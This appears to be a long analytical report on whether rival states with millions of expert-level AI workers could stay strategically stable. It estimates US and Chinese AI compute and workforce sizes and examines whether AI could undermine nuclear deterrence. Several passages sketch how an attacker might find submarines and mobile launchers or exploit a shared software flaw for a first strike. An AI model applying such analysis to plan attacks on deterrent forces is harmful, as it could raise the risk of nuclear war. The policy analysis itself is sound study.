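# Strategic stability between states that each control many expert-level AI workers

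## The question and the ideas it rests on

Several AI companies say they intend to build systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If they succeed, a government and its rivals could each put millions of copies to work at once on code, weapons design, intelligence or diplomacy. The question for international security is whether rival powers could then avoid both war and a race that makes war more likely. Most writers have the United States and China in mind.

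In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, why both countries shouldn't have a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei's phrase means millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and faster than any person. When Amodei asked him to clarify, Patel said he wanted to know why this shouldn't happen, rather than why it won't.

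### Amodei's answer

Amodei made four quite different claims. The first was about the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset what an attacker spends. If AI tilts that balance towards the attacker, he said, the two countries would be in a situation like that between nuclear powers but more dangerous, because either could easily destroy everything.

He argued that nuclear weapons produce a stable balance because they deter. He then considered what happens if neither side knows whose AI would win a fight. Two governments could each put their own chances at 90%. They cannot both be right, but if both believe it, a fight becomes much more likely. Scholars of war call this mutual optimism.

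His remaining claims are political. Governments may use AI to oppress their own people, and if the world splits into two blocs, one of them could come under authoritarian or totalitarian rule that is very hard to displace. He specified that he meant the Chinese government, not the Chinese people. He expects that states will eventually have to negotiate "rules of the road" for AI. He does not want one country or coalition to dictate them, but he wants democracies to have the stronger bargaining position when the talks begin.

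Patel's main objection, raised before Amodei had turned to politics, was that this reasoning looked like a "fully general argument against the diffusion of AI technology". He has a point. The claims about attack and uncertainty do not depend on China or its form of government. If two AI workforces are dangerous because attack is easy, or because nobody knows who would win, then they are dangerous in the hands of any two states with a serious quarrel, and the natural conclusion is that at most one state should have one. Amodei did not contest this. He answered that AI will spread eventually, and went on to discuss authoritarian rule and bargaining. His case for delaying a Chinese country of geniuses in particular has to rest on those later arguments.

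Patel also doubted that there would be any particular moment when states' leverage is compared. Three years earlier he had kept asking Amodei about a turning point two or three years away, but none had come, and AI had simply improved and spread. Amodei replied that AI would keep improving along a smooth curve, but that some points on the curve matter more than others and countries will reach them at different times. For example, a state might become so good at hacking that it could break into any computer system, unless the other side had an equivalent defense. He did not know whether to expect one critical moment, a few, or a "critical window". The claim about leverage is therefore uncertain, because a lead helps negotiators only if it still exists when they negotiate.

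The part of the conversation most relevant to stability concerned a line in Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, to the effect that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. Patel took this to mean that the Chinese Communist Party could not survive the arrival of such AI. Amodei said he had been exploring a strong version of his view without necessarily endorsing it. He added that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would lead those governments to take actions now that could cause instability. He is right, but the point is awkward for him because Beijing could be afraid without hearing a promise of overthrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might calm such fears, says foreign governments could come to worry that Washington would use an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, whether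 or not that advantage is technically possible.

Amodei also argues in the essay that a state without a comparable country of geniuses could not defend itself against a state that had one, and he compares such a conflict to a war between humans and mice. In his view, drones, cyberdefense and other countermeasures would help only a state whose own AI was about as strong. This argument creates a further difficulty, because a Chinese planner who believed it would have a strong reason to build a country of geniuses as fast as possible.

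Finally, Patel asked what harm it might do to withhold the technology from authoritarian countries. He thinks the West was right to trade with an authoritarian China in the 1970s and 1980s, because doing so left more than a billion people much better off. Amodei replied that powerful AI will make growth easy to come by, while fair distribution and political freedom will remain hard to achieve. He would sell authoritarian countries the cures that AI discovers, but not chips or data centers.

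### What an AI workforce is

The definition behind the slogan comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote employee can, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Two further properties matter most for relations between states. The computers that trained the system can later run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

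Amodei repeated this definition in January 2026 and added a thought experiment. Suppose that in about 2027 a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world. It has 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as everyone else. Amodei lists what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about: the country's own intentions, terrorists who use its talents, economic upheaval and the side effects of very rapid change. He also asks what happens if an existing power, such as a dictator, built the country and controls it. That is the case that matters for strategic stability, and this report considers two such countries under rival governments.

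An AI workforce is a large number of copies of an AI system doing expert-level work in parallel, under one state's control or within its reach. This standard is somewhat lower than Amodei's, since the copies need to match competent professionals rather than outdo Nobel laureates. The definition includes AI within a state's reach because private companies own most of the machines. Amodei notes that a government with large data centers on its soil could in principle seize them and use the AI inside for its own ends, even if no company in that country can build a leading model.

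AI workers, like other workers, need things to work with. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He lists other limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of physical experiments, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He therefore rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, and expects AI to overcome many of these limits over time.

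Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than expert-level AI. Much of the writing on AI and war is about this higher bar. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), surveys several widely cited examples. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* explore how rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that other states could not accept the prospect of one state's dominance together with the risk that a state loses control of its AI. These writers fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls it deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible, even with AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks.

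Even if a superintelligence would give its owner a weapon that nobody can now foresee, ten million competent engineers might not. They would find more flaws in software and test more designs on paper, but then they would wait for the same factories and firing ranges as everyone else. An argument about an AI workforce therefore has to show how a particular kind of work would lead to a particular military result. Arguments about superintelligence often skip that step, and Amodei's own writing moves between the two ideas. The limits he lists in 2024 apply to a workforce. His 2026 comparison of humans and mice fits superintelligence, because humans have the advantage over mice through intelligence rather than numbers.

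Evidence about how near current systems are changed quickly during 2026. In February, Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million AI processors, enough to produce several times the text of every book ever written in a single day, but judged that nobody could yet use output on that scale to change the foundations of national power. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that one or two more years of the existing trend would probably bring the country of geniuses. Second-hand reports from the autumn also suggest rapid progress. In November, ABC News reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within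 a year if trends continued, but also that it might not (*AI #195*). A week later, he reported that Levent Alpoge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics (*AI #196*). In December, he found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways (*AI #197*). A great proof is weak evidence that copies of a model can finish ordinary jobs unattended, which is what a state would need from an AI workforce.

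### Four ideas from the Cold War

Writers on rival AI powers take much of their vocabulary from nuclear strategy, a habit that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews. The central term is strategic stability. In their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that it traditionally means rivals deter each other and have no incentive to escalate during a conflict. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, for example, the Soviet Union hinted that it might send troops to Egypt, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear ones. Each could have destroyed the other, and neither found anything to gain by going further. Moscow sent no troops, and a ceasefire took hold.

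The Cold War does not prove that such stability maintains itself. Trinkunas and Lin cite the historian Francis Gavin's observation that the United States never truly accepted that Soviet weapons should deter it, and kept planning for nuclear wars it could win. Pruet and colleagues, who think the early Cold War may be the closest precedent for AI, stress that a stable order took decades of work and that the world needed a great deal of luck to get through several close calls.

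Deterrence of this kind depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If a surprise attack cannot remove the victim's ability to retaliate, the attacker gains nothing by going first. In November 1960 the United States sent its first submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles on patrol. The Soviet Union could hit bombers on a runway with its missiles, but not a submarine it could not locate. Missile submarines still deter attack because they are hard to find, as Pruet and colleagues note. An AI workforce that sped up progress in undersea sensing could therefore weaken deterrence.

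Crisis stability is narrower and means that neither state has an incentive to strike first during a confrontation. It can fail even when both states would prefer peace, because each may come to think that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles became operational, because every day of delay made an attack riskier. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a commentary on a defense website, applies the case to AI. In its account, if AI brings gradual gains, a state that has fallen somewhat behind would lose more from a war than from staying behind. If the gains are abrupt and decisive, that state must strike while it still can or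 accept permanent inferiority. The parallel is loose, because in 1962 the state running out of time to strike was the stronger of the two.

Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build up quickly for fear of falling behind. Missile defense threatened it in the late 1960s, because a system that could shoot down incoming missiles would weaken the other side's retaliation, and the obvious reply was to build more missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each of them only two defended sites, alongside a freeze on the number of missile launchers. They kept adding warheads to their existing missiles, which shows that two powers can be fairly safe from surprise attack and still race. SLDinfo's *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* argues that agreements of this sort worked because each side could observe and count what the other had.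 Inference compute, the computing power that runs trained AI models, limits how many AI workers a state can operate at once. It is harder to count, and SLDinfo notes that there is no established measure of a nation's supply comparable to those governments use to track nuclear stockpiles.

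## How a data center becomes a national workforce

One can estimate how many AI workers a country could run by dividing the amount of text its chips can produce by the amount one worker's job requires. *Counting AGIs*, an early attempt, did the same calculation with computing power instead of text. It also likens the effect of 100 million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, to that of doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

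### From chips to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To turn a model into a worker, engineers run it in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of everything it has done so far, then writes its next step, which might be a search or a few lines of code. Software carries out the step and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. A country's inference compute therefore amounts to the rate at which its chips can write tokens.

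Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that rate for the best chips. Epoch, a research organization that tracks computing power, imagined a single model running on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The model was Kimi K2.6, a freely available Chinese system roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

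The chips sit in racks of 72. Before a rack can write a token, it has to move the model's trillion weights, the numbers that training produced, from memory to the processors, which takes just under a thousandth of a second. Doing this for one user would leave most of the rack's computing power unused, so the rack serves hundreds at once. But each user's job has its own record, which the rack has to fetch again for every new token, so long records slow everything down.

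Epoch first calculated a theoretical output of about 640,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack, then lowered it to 400,000 after comparing its model with 111 real test runs. All the racks together could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens. The figure falls to 6 billion at 25,000 input tokens, about the average for AI coding agents, and to 500 million at 128,000. An expert AI worker on a long project would probably be near the 128,000-token case, since coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens.

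These figures are for late 2025, when Epoch expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* has since reported that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), attributes the gap to the newest chips' larger and faster memory, which lets a GB300 do eight times as much agent work as the older H200. The next generation should add only a factor of about 2.2, and Epoch expects growth to slow. These figures also describe what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch checked a GB300 running Kimi K3, it delivered about half the calculated output.

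### Where the chips are

The latest figures, based on customs and production records, show that 72% of AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share may still be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of each year's new supply at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI also found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%.

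Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total, which would therefore be near two million. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so China's share would be about 13%, reasonably close to the customs figure.

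China's share of AI workers is probably smaller than its share of computing power because it relies more on weaker chips. The newest Nvidia chips provide nearly three-quarters of the world's capacity for agent work but only half of its peak computing power. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal under current US rules. This increases the number of AI workers they can run, but China could hardly rely on those machines in a crisis with the United States.

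### From tokens to workers

The second step, deciding how many tokens make a day's work, is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* attempts it for a single company. It estimates from OpenAI's hardware and message traffic that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, then converts these tokens into workers in two ways.

The first method compares tokens with human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the thinking of 80 million people. The second method uses tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A full workday would then need 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so at 19 trillion tokens a day OpenAI could run between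 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by the estimated power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

The same calculation works for a country. The table below uses Epoch's token rates and the METR-based figure, because completed tasks measure labor better than thinking speed does. It assumes that all other AI chips generate as many tokens per unit of computing power as the new Nvidia ones, that the United States has 72% of the total computing power and China 10%, and that every chip runs AI workers full time.

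| Tokens the model must read per request | AI workers, United States | AI workers, China |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400 million to 4 billion | 50 to 500 million |
| 25,000 | 120 million to 1.2 billion | 16 to 160 million |
| 128,000 | 10 to 100 million | 1.4 to 14 million |

In the last row, the United States could generate 900 million tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch treats as the slowest acceptable speed for one user, the United States could run about 26 million copies at once and China about 3.6 million. Each copy would work at roughly four times the pace of human thought, well short of the 10 to 100 times in Amodei's definition, and running them faster would mean running fewer. Both countries had enough chips at the end of 2025 to run millions of copies of a capable model, but neither had a model that could do an expert's whole job.

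Several of the assumptions are generous. Companies also need chips for training and experiments, and Epoch estimated that OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing power to run models. Older chips are worse at running models, and a model good enough to replace experts may well be larger than Kimi K2.6. Growth since 2025 has the opposite effect. The largest unknown is the number of tokens per unit of useful work, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes as poorly measured. These errors mostly affect both countries alike, so the ratio of about seven American AI workers for every Chinese one is more reliable than either total.

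### Two measures for governments

Pruet and colleagues propose that analysts track a country's AI resources with two simple measures. One is National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. The last row of the table is based on a rough estimate of 900 million tokens per second for the United States and 125 million for China, at the quality of Kimi K2.6. The measure specifies quality because a small model can produce far more tokens on the same chips, but those tokens are worth little if the model can't do the job.

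A second measure, Compute Mobilization Latency, is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and when that power is online. A country with a huge lead in chips spread across many companies might still be slower in a crisis than a rival whose computing is closely tied to its armed forces and intelligence services.

Suppose, for illustration, that one state needs 60 days to mobilize 10 million AI workers, while its rival needs 10 days to mobilize 1.5 million. By day 60, the smaller workforce has done 75 million days of work and the larger one has done none. The larger one catches up by day 69. Slow mobilization could therefore cause a state to lose a confrontation that lasts a few weeks, but it would hardly affect a competition that lasts years.

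Neither measure is easy to apply. A government can estimate a rival's chips from trade records and satellite images, but these sources don't show contracts, security clearances or the quality of a model. Pruet and colleagues offer the two measures as ideas and give no figures for any country.

### Who commands the machines

Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other firms often build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Even a company that has both models and chips may not be able to use all the chips it owns. Google rents out much of its computing power or assigns it to uses other than its AI laboratory. To deploy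 millions of AI workers, the American government would therefore need a model from one firm, chips from several others, and engineers to make them work together on its own networks.

The U.S. government is not going to build its own version soon. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

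Governments ordinarily gain the use of a company's AI workers through a contract, which can break down. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the American military was using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms, and concludes that the United States has not settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. The episode shows that a supplier can resist some military uses, but also that a government may already depend on a model when it comes into conflict with the model's maker.

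A government could also compel companies to supply AI workers. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, American presidents have required companies to fill government orders ahead of others. Congress wrote the act for the factories of the Korean War, and it fits AI less well because the government would need the company's engineers to keep adapting the model after delivery. Amodei has proposed letting the government block the deployment of a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, but that power wouldn't give the government use of the model.

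In China the chain of command is clearer. Beijing has spent the past decade on "military-civil fusion", a plan to move technology such as AI quickly from companies to the armed forces. Segal grants that Chinese firms and the state do not always share the same interests, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge, and he counts the stability of this relationship as a Chinese advantage. That stability might well give China the shorter mobilization time, but the party is still limited by the computing capacity it has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

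### Why a million workers do not do a million times the work

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times its adversary's computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. The answer depends on how well the work can be divided among AI workers.

Researchers who work in parallel often chase the same idea, and the second discovery adds nothing. Economists who study innovation call this "stepping on toes" and commonly model it by having output grow more slowly than labor. If output grows with the square root of labor, a hundred times the workers produce ten times the output, and a million times the workers produce a thousand times the output. An American lead of seven to one in AI workers would shrink to about 2.7 to one in results. Copies of a single model may be especially prone to duplicating work, since they share the same training and are likely to try the same things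 first. But they can also share findings instantly, which human laboratories can't do, so the true exponent could be higher or lower than one half. Nobody has measured it for AI workers on military research.

Steps that can't be sped up set a second limit. Suppose a ten-year weapons program includes two years of physical testing. Even if AI workers finished everything else instantly, the program would still take two years, so they could make it at most five times faster. In general, if a share *s* of the time is fixed and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole program becomes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*) times faster.

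The two limits compound. With a hundred times the workers, the square-root rule cuts the eight years of other work to 0.8, and the program takes 2.8 years. With ten thousand times the workers, it takes just under 2.1 years, so the second hundredfold increase saves only about nine months. A state that wants weapons sooner would eventually gain more from building another test range than another data center.

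The fixed part can shrink, however. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and a wave of AI-designed drugs would jam it. He thinks AI simulation may soon replace many of the slow experiments if regulators prepare to accept it. Simulation could replace some weapons tests in the same way, but military commanders would have to trust it, and they have good reasons to want a real test flight before relying on a missile in a war.

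More computing power may also bring a sudden jump in performance on some tasks. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning against an opponent, where some moves look attractive until one works out their consequences many steps ahead. A side whose AI can look further ahead than its rival's could set traps that the rival can't see, and this advantage would appear abruptly once its AI passed the necessary depth. The argument is theoretical, and in a real war the consequences of a plan depend on weather, morale and enemy decisions that calculation can't fully reveal. Still, the argument shows that the square-root rule can't hold for every kind of work.

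### What early measurements show

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is very fast growth on tasks close to an expert's job. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much more work gets finished.

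The best evidence on that gap comes from software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes findings by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Under the square-root rule, 2.8 times the activity would have produced about 1.7 times as many releases, compared with the actual 1.3. The comparison is loose because lines of code are not workers, but it suggests that the obstacle lies in later steps such as testing, deciding what to build and finding users.

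Research also requires judgment, which AI workers may lack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models have appeared since, but the results suggest that agents can carry out every step of a project without producing something an expert will accept. If a ministry has millions of AI workers whose output experts must check, the number of experts may limit how fast the work gets done.

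### Buying and using the results

A military also has to absorb what its AI workers produce. Several of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed considered this the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't assimilate AI to a person sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues draw a parallel with factory owners, who first used electricity as a direct substitute for the central engine that drove all their machines and took time to find better ways of using it.

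Even companies that build AI take time to adopt it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes how the company's staff adopted its coding agent, Codex. Through August 2025, the average employee spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex. Within about a year, every department, including legal and recruiting, used it as its main AI tool for work. OpenAI had the product in house, an enthusiastic staff and no enemy trying to corrupt its data. Armed forces will probably take longer because they have secret networks, fixed chains of command and heavy penalties for mistakes, though a war could speed up adoption.

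Procurement adds another delay. The Pentagon normally begins planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and a major weapon then takes years more to develop and build. AI workers could improve a design faster than officials can amend the contract. These delays largely don't apply to software, because a state doesn't need a new factory to exploit a flaw it finds in a rival's network or to route its own supplies better. An AI workforce would therefore change cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning well before it changed a country's stock of ships and missiles.

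## Whether an AI workforce could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit what a strong state can do to a weaker one. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters the Kremlin considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this comparison in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with him and Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They think even a state with a great lead in AI would face this limit unless its AI took away its rivals' ability to retaliate.

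In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which is decided by size, strength and skill. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An AI workforce that multiplied a country's output would help it in the first kind of conflict. To avoid the second kind, the country would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or keep the order to fire from reaching them.

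### How certain a first strike has to be

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, regardless of what happens to the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
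|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an attacker would probably suffer retaliation. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, its attempts could fail only about once in 2,000. Each attempt also requires the attacker to find the launcher, track it, get a weapon there in time and have the weapon work. If each of these four steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of destroying one launcher is 96%, and the chance of destroying all 100 is below 2%.

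A flaw shared by all the launchers would break the assumption of independence. For example, every launcher might receive its orders through the same software, and the attacker's AI workers might find a fault in it that they have a 95% chance of exploiting. The exploit would disable all 100 launchers if it worked and none if it failed. The average number of survivors would still be five, but the chance that none survives would rise from 0.6% to 95%.

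Using different kinds of systems protects the defender. If only half the launchers use the faulty software, and the attacker has to destroy the other 50 one at a time with a 95% chance each, its chance of destroying every launcher drops to about 7%. The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across submarines, land-based missiles and bombers partly for this reason. Shared flaws can also make an attack fail. If one program interprets the images from all of the attacker's satellites, a decoy that works against one satellite may work against all of them.

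### Finding submarines

A missile submarine on patrol hides in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea distorts it and adds noise, and modern submarines are designed to be very quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater, according to Winter-Levy. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one would fail.

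*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for finding all of an adversary's submarines. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through clouds, would look for the faint wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light and can detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 meters of the surface, though only in clear weather. These satellites would get only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. The attacker would also need weapons that could reach every submarine within minutes.

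AI workers could design much of this and write the software that combines the data, but someone would still have to launch the satellites and put an enormous number of drones to sea. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that the drones would work, because small vehicles carry little power and struggle to communicate underwater. British and Chinese submarines are easier to watch because they have to pass through known narrow passages, but he thinks that even watching them there would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

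The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no foreign navy could hunt them. Fearon credits this idea to his colleague Andrew Lim.

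These measures help only if the defender sees the danger in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviets were slow to adapt. The United States never became able to destroy the Soviet Union's capacity to retaliate in a first strike, but the episode shows that a major power can leave part of its deterrent exposed for years.

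An AI workforce could create such a weakness faster than a navy can replace its ships. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with the Columbia class, a planned series of twelve American missile submarines. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, before the last submarine's first deployment, the technology would then reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. By their account, this is fifty years beyond the state of science when the last submarine is due to retire, which implies a retirement date of about 2080.

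The tenfold speed is an assumption that leaves out the time sea trials take. If trials make up a fifth of the work and nobody can speed them up, a tenfold gain on the rest would make the whole process about 3.6 times as fast. The example still holds up fairly well. Sensing would take until 2044, instead of 2035, to reach the level otherwise expected in 2080, and the last submarine would still have more than thirty years to serve.

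The weaker step is the inference that better science would make submarines detectable. Fifty extra years of research might instead confirm that they are very hard to find at sea. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommends, worked through the likely moves and countermoves and concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. But his estimate assumes that both sides have time to respond, and Pruet's example is about losing that time.

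### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move in short bursts. AI is well suited to finding them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures for training a program to recognize them. An attacker would need enough radar satellites for continuous coverage, software to pick launchers out of ordinary traffic, and a fast link from the satellites to its weapons.

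Horowitz points out that even a perfect sighting soon goes out of date. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China, and in 30 minutes a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,250 square kilometers. Pimpale suggests using missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories, which could travel 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes and so shrink the circle to about 140 square kilometers. The size of the circle matters because the usual plan in unclassified studies is to cover all of it with nuclear explosions, and an attacker has a limited number of warheads.

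Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang nets over roads, drive its launchers faster and build dummy trucks. An attacker with 1,500 warheads to spare can aim 15 at each of 100 launchers, but only three at each target if the defender adds 400 convincing dummies. In a crisis the defender could also shoot down its rival's satellites to open gaps in their coverage, though the rival might take this as the start of a war.

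An AI workforce probably threatens mobile missiles more than submarines, because a shortage of analysts now helps protect the missiles. The defender may not notice that its missiles have become easier to find. Winter-Levy observes that a state could suddenly get much better at interpreting images it already collects without building anything its rivals can see. Thousands of new ocean sensors or missile interceptors would be much harder to hide.

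### Stopping the missiles that survive

With a good missile defense, an attacker wouldn't need a perfect first strike. Suppose it again has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and its defenses have a 90% chance of stopping each warhead that the surviving launchers fire. If each launcher carries one warhead, the chance that none gets through is about 61%, compared with 0.6% without defenses. If each carries ten, the chance is about 4%.

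Nobody is close to stopping 90% of a large nuclear attack. A defense has to detect the launches, follow warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them, all in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

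A missile is easiest to hit just after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. An interceptor in orbit would have to be close by at that moment, but satellites circle the Earth, so most interceptors would be out of range at any given time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile. It gives no source for the number, but it is right that stopping even one missile would take many interceptors. A rival could make the number needed much larger by launching many missiles at once from the same area.

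Pimpale thinks AI could make defense affordable. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. He argues that aerospace companies mostly pay for intellectual work, which AI could do. Research and development account for 28% to 48% of spending at two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and administration and sales account for another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% pays for production, including materials and technicians.

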